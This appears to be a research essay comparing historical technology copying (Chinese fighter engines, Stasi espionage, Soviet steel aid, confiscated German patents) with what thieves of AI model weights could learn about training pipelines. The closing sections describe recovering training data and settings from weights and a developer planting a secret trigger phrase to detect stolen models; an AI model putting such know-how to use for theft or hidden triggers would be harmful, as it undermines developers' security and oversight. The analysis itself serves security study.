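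An engineer with a captured engine can measure a blade and analyse its alloy, but cannot tell from it how fast the foundry cooled the casting, how it kept impurities out, or how many blades it scrapped before it got one right. Much of this is tacit knowledge, like that of the laser builders whom Collins interviewed. Mauro Gilli told Gady in an interview that tiny mistakes, such as impurities in the casting or cooling holes of slightly the wrong diameter, can lead to catastrophe. In some parts, an error of a tenth of a millimetre can make the engine stall. A recipient also needs machine tools more precise than any commercial company uses, according to Gilli and Gilli, so it cannot borrow them from its car industry.

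China tried most of the available ways to get a jet engine. In the 1950s it made Soviet turbojets, which are simpler than turbofans, under licence. The first was a success, but the second, which had 2,521 parts, 46 per cent more than the first, failed its tests in 1958 and was not approved until 1963. In 1975 Britain sold China 50 Spey turbofans with full production rights and technical help, but by 2011 only one type of Chinese aircraft, a fighter-bomber, used the Spey or its Chinese version. In the 1990s China bought the Su-27's engine, the AL-31, without the right to make it.

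The WS-10 was China's attempt to do without Russia's AL-31 engine. The Aviationist reports that its designers drew on both the AL-31 and the CFM56, a Western airliner engine. In 2011 it came close to the AL-31's performance but took twice as long to build up thrust, which could be fatal to a pilot who had to restart it in the air. Chengdu fitted the first J-20s with Russian engines and switched to an improved WS-10 around 2019. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, part of the US Department of the Air Force, notes that dependence on Russian engines left China vulnerable to a single supplier. Chinese engineers had been working on fighter turbofans since the 1980s, so it took them three decades or more to get one into their best fighter.

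The WS-10 was still a stopgap for the J-20, which was designed for a more powerful engine, the WS-15. The WS-15 should let the aircraft supercruise, or fly faster than sound without the afterburner, which burns fuel very quickly. The F-22 has supercruised since 2005. In 2019 Gilli and Gilli wrote that a WS-15 had exploded during a ground test and that Chinese engineers had apparently not found a solution. TextOre's *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (2021) projected that the engine would enter service around 2025 and estimated its thrust at 32,000 to 40,000 pounds. By March 2023 the engine was in flight tests.

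Photographs since then appear to show J-20s with the new engine. China has not published the WS-15's thrust, how long it runs between overhauls or how many have been made, so outsiders cannot tell whether China is mass-producing engines that perform well and last long enough for an air force's needs. If the 2025 date is right, the WS-15 came 20 years after the F-22's engine, a much longer lag than the J-20's own.

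### The argument from complexity

Gilli and Gilli base their case on engines, software and stealth. They argue that a copier gains on the originator only if it can fairly easily build up the ability to use foreign designs and if the originator's know-how spreads before the product is obsolete. In their view, both conditions held around 1900, but neither holds for the most advanced weapons now, because these have become much more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 needed about 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 needs 5.6 million.

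A copier that is slightly less careful than the originator suffers more as the number of parts grows. Suppose that a factory makes each part correctly 99.99 per cent of the time and that one bad part spoils the aircraft. About 95 per cent of aircraft with 500 parts would then be sound, but almost none with 300,000 parts would be. To reach 95 per cent with 300,000 parts, the factory could make only about one bad part in six million. Real aircraft tolerate many faults, so these figures exaggerate the effect.

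Their best examples do not involve theft. Japan developed its F-2 fighter from the American F-16 with American cooperation, but the result was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much. The US Navy could not reproduce Fogbank, a material used in its own nuclear warheads, because the staff who had made it had left and few records remained. Recovering the process took about a decade and cost more than $90 million according to the article, or $69 million according to the same two scholars in The Washington Post's *Is China’s Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019).

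The Washington Post piece qualifies the lock-in argument by noting that stolen data helps most when the recipient is "almost there" and faces only one or a few remaining hurdles. Engineers on the F-117 estimated that the last 10 per cent of the work accounted for 40 per cent of the cost. Theft therefore becomes more useful as the recipient's own research improves, and copying and research may reinforce each other.

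Gilli and Gilli test their theory by comparing China with imperial Germany. In 1906 Britain commissioned the Dreadnought, whose turbines and heavy guns of a single caliber made every existing battleship obsolete.

| | Germany and the Dreadnought | China and the F-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 88% (1890–1916) | 3,092% (1991–2017) |
| Military spending | doubled | rose about tenfold |
| Access to foreign know-how | limited, and little used | very wide, through investment, joint ventures and espionage |
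| Outcome in the authors' judgement | equal or better within 3 to 5 years | still inferior after 20 years |

Germany managed this although Admiral Tirpitz, who ran its navy, had obstructed research on turbines. By 1910–11 German firms were making turbines as good as Britain's, and six inches of Krupp armour protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British armour. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British heavy shells hit, compared with 2.3 per cent of German ones. China did worse than Germany despite having far more money and access.

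The comparison is weaker than it looks in the table, which counts Germany's years from the Dreadnought's appearance but China's from the start of its own programme in the late 1990s. Counted from the F-22's entry into service, China needed 12 years to field a stealth fighter, though an inferior one. Development had also slowed for everyone. Britain built the Dreadnought in little more than a year, while the United States took 19 years from the first prototype contracts in 1986 to put the F-22 into service. Relative to the originator's development time, China was quicker than Germany.

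The German case also provides little evidence about copying, because German yards did not use their early knowledge of the all-big-gun design and the navy ignored the intelligence it received. Germany caught up because it had excellent steel and chemical industries. This supports the claim that a country's own industry matters more than its spies, but it is weak evidence that imitation used to be easy.

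Even if Gilli and Gilli are right about fighters, their point about precise parts does not apply to stolen AI weights, which nobody has to manufacture.

### Farley's objections and the reply

The political scientist Robert Farley accepted much of this but doubted how widely it applied. In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), he noted that the Dreadnought mostly rearranged existing technology, and that Japan and the United States were first to think of a ship with only big guns. He thought precision-guided weapons were a better modern parallel, since they also combine existing parts and China had mastered them more successfully than stealth. He also thought Gilli and Gilli gave too little attention to export controls, intellectual property law and the legal arms trade, in which the seller cooperates and may pass on more than a hacker can steal.

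In The Diplomat, Gilli and Gilli replied that they were explaining change over 150 years, and that differences between kinds of innovation within any one period are small by comparison. They also denied that the Dreadnought was a simple rearrangement, because its turbines and long-range fire control were new or still under development. By the same standard, they said, one could call the F-22 a rearrangement, since its stealth improved on the F-117's. An F-117 reflects about as much radar energy as a golf ball, and an F-22 about as much as a marble.

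The reply defends the choice of cases but doesn't address Farley's point about simpler weapons, which a much older episode supports. In 1958 a Taiwanese fighter hit a Chinese MiG-17 with an American Sidewinder missile, which stuck in the fuselage without exploding. China gave the missile to the Soviet Union, where engineers copied it successfully. One of them compared the missile to a university course in missile design. The history of the J-11 also supports Farley's point about the arms trade. Shenyang learned how to build a modern fighter with the help of Russian kits, documents and technicians, and its later unlicensed work depended on that training.

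Farley had also observed that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. Gilli and Gilli replied that second place may be of little use when aircraft have to evade radar, because a few badly fitted screws can make an aircraft visible to it. This is a good point about a war between China and the United States, but it says little about lock-in. China began far behind Russia and Western Europe, yet by 2017 it had a stealth fighter in service and they did not.

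### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

The two scholars said that China would not erode American superiority "any time soon", but acknowledged that some countries might catch up with time and effort. By 2025, outside estimates put the J-20 fleet at between 200 and more than 300. The United States built 187 F-22s for service before ending production, though manufacturers had also delivered over 1,000 F-35s to the United States and its allies. China can now make stealth fighters in large numbers, so any strong version of the claim that imitation fails is wrong.

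The J-20's quality is much harder to judge because the aircraft has no known combat record and the Chinese military keeps its performance secret. Nobody has published a measurement of how well radar can detect a J-20 in service. CSIS's *Does China's J-20 Rival Other Stealth Fighters?* treats it as a true fifth-generation aircraft, one with stealth, supersonic cruise and closely integrated electronics, although its ability to cruise at supersonic speed depends on its engines.

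China's older designs have seen combat. In May 2025 Pakistani J-10Cs, a later version of the J-10, fired Chinese missiles at Indian aircraft. Pakistan claimed several kills, and The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China’s military capabilities* quotes a Pakistani air vice marshal who said that the number "could have been higher". American officials told reporters that J-10s had shot down at least two Indian aircraft, and India admitted losses but did not say how many. Both sides fired from long range, so the missiles, the radar and the exchange of data between aircraft probably mattered more than the fighter itself. The J-10C has only one engine, reportedly a WS-10, and a manufacturer that sells a single-engine fighter abroad must trust the engine far more than China could in 2011.

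Exports are weaker evidence of quality, because a country that buys fighters is also choosing an ally. The J-7 sold well in the 1980s to countries that wanted a cheap fighter, including Sri Lanka, Iran and Bangladesh. The Su-27 licence barred China from exporting the J-11. Pakistan received its first J-10Cs in 2022. By 2025 no other country had received any, while about twenty had bought or ordered the F-35.

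Two new Chinese aircraft do not fit the pattern of copying. In late December 2024, people filmed a large one with three engines, apparently Chengdu's, and a smaller one, apparently Shenyang's. Neither has a tail, which reduces the radar energy they reflect but makes them harder to keep stable. They therefore depend on flight-control software, one of the areas where Gilli and Gilli had found China weakest. The third engine may compensate for weak engines, though it could also add range or electrical power.

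In March 2025 the United States chose Boeing to build its next fighter, the F-47, and said that experimental aircraft for the programme had been flying for several years, so America probably flew such designs first, in secret. But China had no finished foreign aircraft of this type to copy, and it flew its own while the F-47 was still years from its first flight. TextOre expected China's next generation to enter service by 2035. Until one side's aircraft enters service, the two cannot be compared on mass production and service, which are stricter tests. China is still a follower in the aircraft its squadrons fly, by 10 to 12 years at entry into service and by more in engines, but it may no longer be one in new designs.

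### What copying contributed

China's recovery from a 20-year lag is evidence against lock-in, since it copied throughout. The shorter lag does not prove that copying helped, because much else also changed. Military spending rose from $23 billion in 1991 to $228 billion in 2017, and Mauro Gilli estimated investment in aircraft engines alone at more than $20 billion over a decade. Matt McInnis, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, credits Russian technology and espionage with cutting the gap from 20 or 30 years to 10 or 15, but he gives no way to separate their effect from that of the spending. James Lewis testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2014 that he thought foreign investment had transferred more technology to China than anything else, mainly by teaching manufacturing skills.

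China's two main fighter makers offer a rough comparison. Shenyang spent the years after 1996 on the Su-27 and its relatives, while Chengdu designed the J-10. The air force then chose Chengdu for the J-20, and Shenyang's stealth fighter, the J-35, entered service about eight years after the J-20. This is what we would expect if copying had drawn Shenyang's engineers away from their own designs. But Chengdu had also copied the MiG-21 and had Israeli help, and the government decided which factory received which project. Copying also did not prevent Shenyang from eventually producing the J-35 and apparently one of the tailless aircraft.

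Engines are the better test of whether China was held back by a lack of practice or a lack of information. McInnis says that Chinese spies concentrated on jet engines "almost more than anything else", and an American court convicted one who had tried to obtain fan technology from GE Aviation and other companies. From 1992, China also had Russian engines to take apart. Yet its lag lasted longest in engines, which improved only after decades of casting, testing and failure. Spying may have shortened that period, but it could not replace the practice.

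## Statistical studies of espionage and technology transfer

Economists have estimated how much foreign technology helps or harms its recipients by comparing industries or factories that received different amounts of it. Their studies cover East German espionage, Soviet aid to Chinese steelworks and German patents that the United States seized in the First World War.

### The Stasi's records

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, kept a database of the scientific and technical information that its informants in the West supplied. The database, which survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck, holds 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989. Each has a date, a source and a few keywords, such as "microelectronics", "metallurgy" or "IBM". Most informants were salaried employees, usually engineers or scientists and often of middle rank. Half of them delivered four items or fewer, while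 one at the East German embassy in Washington delivered 5,344.

Firms could also ask the Stasi for specific technology. The Stasi opened a branch office inside the optical company Carl Zeiss Jena. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann applied on the company's behalf for documents and samples of a 1-megabit memory chip, then among the most advanced. By September 1988 informants had delivered a sample, the chip's technology and information on how to manufacture such circuits.

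In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used the keywords to assign the items to 16 industrial sectors, then compared the flow of information into each sector with its productivity relative to West Germany between 1970 and 1989.

Some statistical studies of espionage measure total factor productivity, which is how much a sector produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Suppose a sector's workforce grows by 3 per cent and its machinery by 6 per cent, and labour accounts for two-thirds of production and capital for one-third. The extra workers and machines would raise output by 4 per cent. If output rises by 7 per cent, the other 3 percentage points are growth in total factor productivity, which can come from better technology or better organisation.

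The two economists tested whether a sector's productivity gap narrowed more over the next three years when the Stasi had brought in more information relative to the sector's output. They controlled for patenting on both sides, the initial size of the gap, lasting differences between sectors, and events that affected every sector in the same year.

One standard deviation (a measure of how far values typically lie from the average) more information narrowed the gap by about 7 percentage points. BSE's *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, puts the standard deviation at 1.4 items per million euros of output. The points are on a logarithmic scale, so a West German lead of 3 to 1 would shrink to about 2.8 to 1. The same increase in information narrowed the gap in output per worker by 5.5 points.

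### How far to trust the estimate

The Stasi chose where to spy, so a simple comparison of sectors could be misleading. If planners were expanding a sector, its firms would probably have asked for more stolen documents, and its productivity might have risen anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore used instrumental variables to isolate differences in the flow of information that were unrelated to a sector's prospects.

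One version of the analysis used only items from informants who were already active at the start of the period, since the Stasi could not have recruited them in response to later events. The other examined what happened when informants suddenly stopped reporting. The first method gave an effect on output per worker one and a half times as large as the simple comparison did, and the second gave one three times as large.

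Neither method is conclusive. The Stasi may have placed its early informants in industries it expected to grow, and Glitz and Meyersson could not find out why informants stopped. If the Stasi dropped some because it lost interest in a declining sector, the second method has the same problem as the simple comparison.

With only 16 sectors, the estimates are also imprecise. In their online appendix, Glitz and Meyersson report a test designed for small numbers of groups, which gives the probability of an effect at least this large if espionage had done nothing. For output per worker, that probability is about 13 per cent in the simple comparison, 35 per cent with the early informants and 19 per cent with the departing ones. Economists usually look for less than 5 per cent. Without the electronics sector, the simple estimate falls by about a third and could be zero. Over one-year periods, the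 estimate based on departing informants suggests that espionage widened the gap, but their departures predict the flow of information poorly over so short a time.

Glitz and Meyersson checked whether spies had merely been most active in industries where West Germany was slowing down. If so, West Germany should also have lost ground in those industries to other Western countries. They found no sign of this, which supports their main result. Espionage probably raised East German productivity, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

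### A narrower gap that stayed wide

According to the published estimate, the ratio of East to West German productivity at the end of the Cold War would have been 13.3 per cent lower without espionage. For example, a hypothetical ratio of 30 per cent would have been about 26 per cent.

East Germany remained far behind West Germany despite its espionage. About two-thirds of the items that the economists could assign to a sector went to electronics, yet West German electronics workers produced on average about seven times as much as East German ones. Over the period, this gap in output per worker hardly changed, while the gap in total factor productivity widened by about 3.5 points every three years. East German workers outproduced West German ones in only one of the 16 sectors, energy and water. Espionage kept the gap smaller than it would otherwise have been.

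The gains came mainly from a few high-quality items and were larger in sectors closer to the West German frontier. The larger gains near the frontier fit Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity and Gilli and Gilli's remark that stolen data helps most when the recipient is already close to succeeding. They fit less well with Gerschenkron's argument that the furthest behind have the most to gain from borrowing. This evidence suggests that a recipient whose own research decays would also get less from its spies.

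### The research that espionage displaced

Glitz and Meyersson found that espionage tended to crowd out East Germany's own research. In an article reposted by OODA Loop, Meyersson called espionage a way to keep up, but "not a strategy to become a world leader".

The size of this effect is less clear than its direction. The abstract of the published paper does not mention it. In the introduction to their 2017 working paper, the two economists write in one place that espionage "tended to" crowd out research and in another that it replaced open innovation "to a large extent", but they give no figure for either. The finding has no equivalent of the 7-point estimate for productivity, so it cannot be used to calculate how much research a given theft destroys.

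The study also uses patent applications to measure research, because no consistent figures exist for research spending by sector. In the few years in which the East German statistical office published other measures, such as the number of university staff working in research, patent applications closely matched them. But engineers who adapt a stolen process may do a great deal of research that they cannot patent, since someone else invented the process. Some of the decline in applications may therefore reflect a shift to such research. Espionage also did not end East German invention. Relative to output, the electronics sector applied for slightly more patents than its West German counterpart, although its low output raises that ratio.

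It is even harder to establish whether the lost research did any harm. In one version of the regressions, the productivity gap widened in sectors where West Germany was further ahead in patenting, but this link disappears once the economists control for the initial size of the gap. The main estimate of the benefits of the stolen information holds patenting constant, so it excludes whatever East Germany lost if that information discouraged research.

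The three-year window is also better for measuring the benefits of espionage than its costs, which may take longer to appear. And East Germany never had to rely on its own research alone. The flow of information peaked in 1988 at 15,658 items, and the Berlin Wall fell the following year.

The historian Kristie Macrakis thinks the programme failed. She argues that spying required secrecy while science needed openness, and that East German innovation suffered as the state put more money into stealing technology. In her account, espionage worked well for products such as IBM's mainframes but stalled when East Germany turned to advanced chips. Glitz and Meyersson call the programme a success. The two judgements are compatible, because Macrakis considered East Germany's ability to innovate, while the economists considered how productive its factories would have been without the spies.

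The study therefore gives some support to the claim that copying damages research, but it does not show lock-in. East Germany's planned economy or the trade embargo against it could have kept it behind even without any spying. The embargo probably also made espionage more valuable to East Germany than it would be to a country that can buy most of the technology it needs.

### Machines with and without training

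Espionage usually brings in a mixture of documents, samples and advice, so it is hard to tell what each contributes. Soviet aid to China came closer to an experiment. In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to build copies of its own factories in China, equip them with the newest machinery and send experts to train the Chinese staff. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) follows 304 of the programme's steel plants for four decades.

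In July 1960 the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped deliveries. By then 98 plants had received both machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither and kept using old Chinese equipment. Most of the difference in what plants received came from Soviet delays, including factory fires, railway accidents and interpreters who were slow to learn Chinese.

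Three of the plants were meant to duplicate the same blast furnace plant in Volgograd. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan were shipped in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. Soviet experts reached Baotou in 1958, but Moscow recalled them before they could go to Tangshan. A foreign specialist who visited in the early 1960s found systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan, which had the same type of furnace, he saw workers "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount of their output.

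For the first two years, the plants that received only machines did no better than the plants without Soviet aid. After seven years they were producing 12 per cent more steel, but the advantage then shrank, and after 20 years it was no longer statistically significant. The effect of training grew over time. Plants with both machines and training produced 7.9 per cent more than plants with machines alone after two years, 19.1 per cent more after 20 years and 48.7 per cent more after 40.

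The trained plants pulled ahead because they kept improving. In the 1960s and 1970s, when China had little contact with other countries, only these plants developed new steelmaking processes, made more high-quality steel and replaced the Soviet machines with modern ones. After China opened to trade in 1978, they exported more high-quality steel and depended much less on Western machinery. Soviet experts had taught their staff mathematics, physics, chemistry, planning and quality control as well as furnace operation, in courses meant to last about three years.

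Giorcelli and Li support their comparison by showing that the three groups had similar output, productivity and staff in the year before the aid was due, and similar trends for five years before that. They used annual reports from the steel industry's association, in which managers had reasons to exaggerate, but they also checked separate ministry records of which technologies each plant adopted. No plant received training without machines, so the effect of training alone is unknown.

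The results suggest that machines without know-how bring a temporary advantage. They do not support the stronger claim that copying does lasting harm, because the plants that received only machines lost their lead but did no worse on upgrading and exports than the plants with no Soviet aid.

A recipient can use stolen weights, like the Soviet machines, without knowing how to make a successor, and a model goes out of date much faster than a furnace. But the Chinese plants had few engineers of their own, and a Western embargo kept them from buying better equipment until 1978. An AI developer that trains its own models would already have some of the know-how that the Soviet experts had to teach. Theft would rarely bring in as much know-how as those experts did, though, because the Soviet Union was trying to help.

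### Patents without people

During the First World War the United States confiscated the American patents of German companies, which dominated organic chemistry. From 1919 the Chemical Foundation licensed 727 of the chemical patents to 326 American firms. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) uses this episode to study what happens to a country's own inventors when its firms may copy foreign inventions without the owners' consent.

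Anyone could already read the patents, so the firms gained permission to make the products but not the help of the German chemists who knew how. The Winthrop Chemical Company had bought the German firm Bayer's machinery as well as its patents, but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody else knew how to run the machines. Du Pont's first batches of the blue dye indigo came out green. In trials for a court case in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia failed to make a gout drug from a confiscated patent.

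Some of the missing knowledge was secret rather than tacit. The German firm BASF had described the apparatus, temperatures and pressures of its ammonia process in detail, but left out how it prepared the catalysts. American firms needed nearly a decade to replicate the process.

Moser and Voena compared 336 narrow fields of chemistry in which American firms had taken at least one licence with about 6,900 others, using almost 130,000 patents from 1875 to 1939. In the licensed fields, American inventors produced about 20 per cent more patents after the war than they otherwise would have. The effect first became statistically clear in patents granted in 1927 and was strongest from 1931. The patent office took about three years to grant a patent, so the main rise in inventive work came six to nine years after most of the licences.

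Firms tended to license patents in fields where American inventors had been weak, which could have made the benefit look smaller than it was. Moser and Voena found a larger effect when they instead used the number of German patents available in each field, whether or not anyone licensed them. French inventors, who could not take the licences, showed no similar increase. When Moser and Voena counted each patent only in its main field, the increase fell to 8 per cent and might be due to chance, although fields with more licences still had more new patents.

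Du Pont's own patenting rose about four times as much in fields where it held a licence as in fields where only other firms did. This suggests that firms learned mainly by making the products themselves, though Du Pont may have chosen licences in fields where it already planned research. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that compulsory licensing of the confiscated patents was associated with 28 per cent more invention in Germany in the affected fields, so a recipient may have to catch up with an originator that speeds up in response.

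The American case suggests that someone who steals an AI developer's code and notes but cannot question its researchers would progress slowly at first but would not be permanently held back. By the 1930s other chemists were citing American research much more often. Refugee scientists from Germany further strengthened American chemistry, but they began to arrive in 1933, after patenting in the licensed fields had already risen.

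Patenting rose after copying in the United States and fell alongside it in East Germany. One possible reason is that the American firms received a single batch of ageing patents and had to invent newer products themselves, while East German managers could ask the Stasi for each new product. Another is that the American firms competed for customers and could profit from improving on a German dye. The two studies cannot separate these explanations, but under either one the effect on research depends on the recipient's incentives after the theft.

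## What a model's weights reveal and what they leave out

The American chemists who licensed BASF's ammonia patents knew the apparatus, temperatures and pressures, but not how to prepare the catalysts. Someone who steals a model's weights is in nearly the opposite position, with a working product but no instructions for making another. Researchers have begun to measure how much a recipient could work out from the weights about how the model was made.

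### What the file shows

A weight file is a list of large tables of numbers called tensors. The forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* suggests that a thief would find the size of every table, probably a useful name for each, and sometimes notes on the architecture. Even without names or notes, the sizes and order of the tables give a good idea of how many layers the network has and what each one does.

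The number of weights can be calculated from the file's size and numerical format. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* that a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes in a common format that uses 2 bytes per weight. A 64-gigabyte file in that format holds 32 billion weights, as many as the larger Olmo 3 model has. The format doesn't reliably show how the developer trained the model, because developers often round the weights afterwards to make the model cheaper to run.

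Some architectural choices add no weights. In three of every four layers of Olmo 3, for example, each token (a word or part of a word) can draw only on the 4,096 tokens before it, which keeps running costs down. The tables of weights would be the same size without this rule. Developers usually keep such details in a short settings file. A thief without that file would have to try the likely alternatives and see which produced sensible text. One forum contributor thought this would be quick for standard choices. Another recalled that getting Gemma, one of Google's open-weight models, to run properly took a fair amount of work, even with a paper that described it and a faulty program to start from.

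Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list many inventions that have improved AI models, and only a few of them are visible in the weights. One is the mixture of experts, in which the network sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. It is visible because each sub-network has its own tables. Most of the others concern training, and a thief could learn little or nothing about them from the finished weights. They include the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights, the precautions that keep a long run from failing, the filters that clean the data, and the software that splits the work between thousands of chips.

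### What Olmo 3's developers published beside the weights

The pipeline that the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, published with Olmo 3 shows what a thief who took only the final weights would lack.

| Part of the pipeline | What the institute published |
|---|---|
| Pre-training data | 5.9 trillion tokens, selected from a cleaned pool of 9 trillion |
| Data for a second stage, mainly mathematics, code and general knowledge | 100 billion tokens, from a pool of 2 trillion |
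| Long documents for a third stage | 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model, from a pool of 640 billion |
| Post-training data | Worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement-learning tasks, in separate sets for different versions of the model |
| Code | Programs for cleaning data, removing duplicates, pre-training and post-training |
| Tests | A test suite, and a program that keeps test questions out of the training data |
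| Records | Training logs, settings and the intermediate models from every stage |

The weights are too small to contain the pre-training data. If a token takes up about 4 bytes of text, the data comes to roughly 24 terabytes, about 370 times the size of the 32-billion-weight model in a 2-byte format. The data also took work to assemble. For example, Ettinger and colleagues converted scientific papers from PDF into plain text, which gave them 22.3 million documents longer than 8,000 tokens. They needed long documents to extend the amount of text the model can handle at once to about 65,000 tokens.

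The intermediate models matter because a developer can go back to one and train it differently. The institute published the base model it used to make its thinking model, but Alibaba released the finished version of its 32-billion-weight Qwen 3 without the base. A thief who took only a finished model would be in the same position as someone who downloads that Qwen 3 model.

Developers need repeated trials to find good training settings, including the learning rate, one of the most important, which controls how far each step of training moves the weights. For the first stage of post-training, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, which cost about $74,000 at the $2 per chip-hour they assume. A thief would have the resulting model but not the learning rate used to train it. Even knowing the rate would be of limited use, because the team had to search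 for the best settings for each base model. A recipient who wanted to build a successor would gain more from knowing how to run the search efficiently.

Developers also need tests that show early on which recipe is better. Small trial models often score no better than chance on hard questions, so ordinary tests can make small experiments useless. Ettinger and colleagues compared results from 70 open-weight models and from 25 models that the institute had trained at various small scales, to find tests that gave a usable signal. For small models, they measured the probability the model assigned to the right answer instead of counting right answers. They could then develop the recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer and quickly apply it to the larger one.

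The software that runs the chips affects how long training takes. The institute's programs used about 41 per cent of the chips' theoretical speed when they trained the 32-billion-weight model. A recipient whose software reached half of that would need about twice as long for the same run. New software also made the institute's reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores its answers, about four times as fast. The final reinforcement-learning runs for the first large thinking model took about 5 days and would have taken about 20 at the old speed.

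Failed experiments are the hardest part of a pipeline to publish or steal. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for one of its models cost $5.6 million in compute, a figure it said excluded earlier research and experiments. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the hardware serves many models, but they suggest that the final run was a small part of the expense.

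A thief can also download Olmo 3's pipeline. At the end of 2025, the institute's 32-billion-weight thinking model, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 96.2 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 95.4 for Qwen 3 of the same size. It scored 57.5 per cent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 67.3 for Qwen 3. The institute used about a sixth as many training tokens as Alibaba. A thief therefore has to reinvent only what the originator knows that is not yet public. That could still be a great deal for the largest models, because the institute tested its recipe only up to 32 billion weights.

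### Experiments on recovering the training data

Developers often publish both a base model and a fine-tuned version, which they have trained further on a smaller set of examples, without publishing those examples. Morris and colleagues tried to find substitutes in a collection of public text. Each training example pushes a model's weights in some direction, so their program searched for examples whose combined push pointed from the base model towards the fine-tuned one. It used the fine-tuned model to label them, and the researchers then trained the base model on the 1,000 examples the program had selected.

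| Task | Trained on random public text | Trained on selected public text | Trained on the real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort news articles into 4 topics | 65.6% correct | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Sort factual articles into 14 classes | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Judge whether film reviews are favourable | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The selected text recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy on the news task, but only about a third or two-fifths on the others. It worked as a substitute for the training data even though it was only slightly closer to that data than random text was. On the researchers' measure of distance from the real data, random text scored 1.11, the selected text 1.07, and a set made up entirely of real examples 0.685. The choice of public text also mattered a great deal. When the program could search only film reviews, accuracy on the 14-class task was 11 per cent.

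These results come from versions of one small model, GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights. The researchers had fine-tuned each version on 10,000 short texts. In a separate test on web text, the selected examples also worked better than random ones for models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights. The method starts from the base model, so it would not help a thief who had only the finished one. A thief who had both might be able to use it on a larger model's post-training data, but it seems less likely to work for pre-training, which starts from random numbers and uses far more text.

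Other methods estimate only the proportions of each kind of data. *WARP* (2026) estimates the mix of subject areas in a model's fine-tuning data from its weights. *LLMSurgeon* (2026) estimates the pre-training mix from text the model generates, assuming that code from a model statistically resembles the code in its training data. The estimate needs correcting because a model may not generate each kind of text in exactly the proportion it was trained on. A recipient who knew that a fifth of the data was code would still not know which code it was or how the originator had cleaned it.

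Recipients may also learn something from the tokenizer, the small file used to split text into tokens. Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary from a sample of text. According to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), someone with the tokenizer and a few examples from each likely source can roughly reconstruct the sample's mixture of sources. But a developer may use a tokenizer based on someone else's. Olmo 3's derives from one that OpenAI made, so this method would probably describe OpenAI's sample, not the institute's data.

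Researchers can also train a network to infer properties of other models from their weights. In *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026), such a network learned to predict how much of a model's training text came from Shakespeare, simple stories and Wikipedia. The models had only 90,000 to 150,000 weights, and the researchers needed many of them with known mixtures to train the network. To do the same for leading models, a thief would have to train many models of comparable size, and anyone able to do that would have little need to know the mixture.

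### Language models that read weights

A language model can also read the weights as text. Takehi and colleagues gave small networks' weights to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked what each network did. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, fixing the marking rules in advance and including 10 untrained networks as a check. Claude recognised all 10 as untrained.

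Given four trained networks that played Atari games, each with about 13,600 weights, Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It identified Pong and Freeway every time but never identified Ms. Pac-Man. The weights showed which parts of the console's memory the network used, and Claude worked out the game partly by recalling which one kept its ball or paddle there.

Claude was much worse at identifying training data. Kundu trained three language models of about 7 million weights on Python code, on Japanese in Roman letters and on English, and removed the parts that connect each network to particular characters. Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts, though each time it correctly found the component that the model used to continue a repeated pattern. Takehi and colleagues had reported that Astra named the right language in all six attempts, but they used different networks and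 had no untrained networks for comparison. Until someone tests Claude and Astra on the same networks, it is unclear whether Astra is better at this or Takehi's networks were easier.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes another experiment in which language models filled gaps with familiar guesses, this time about which pictures small image networks had trained on. If a network takes images of 32 by 32 pixels and has ten outputs, those facts alone suggest CIFAR-10, a popular collection of small photographs, without any reading of the weights. The language models recovered some real structure, but in one case identified a frog in a network's version of a satellite picture of forest.

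Sometimes a setting can also be recovered from the weights of a small network. Training software sets the initial weights in a known pattern, and training doesn't change the weights of unused inputs. In one attempt, Claude noticed this pattern, worked out how many inputs the network used, and identified its task. This is far from recovering the learning rates or the order of the data for a model with billions of weights.

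The original developer may find it easier than the thief to establish a model's lineage, meaning which earlier model it came from. Banerjee suggests a developer could train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious model that appeared on the market. A recipient that feared discovery might therefore keep the stolen model off the market and lose what it could have learned from customers. Goodman thought Soviet computer makers suffered from a similar lack of information.

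### What a holder of weights can do without the pipeline

A recipient with enough chips can run the model straight away and fine-tune it for particular jobs on a modest number of examples. It can also use the model to write training data for another model or grade another model's answers. In the experiment by Morris and colleagues, the fine-tuned model labelled the public text used to train the new model, so the researchers needed no human labels.

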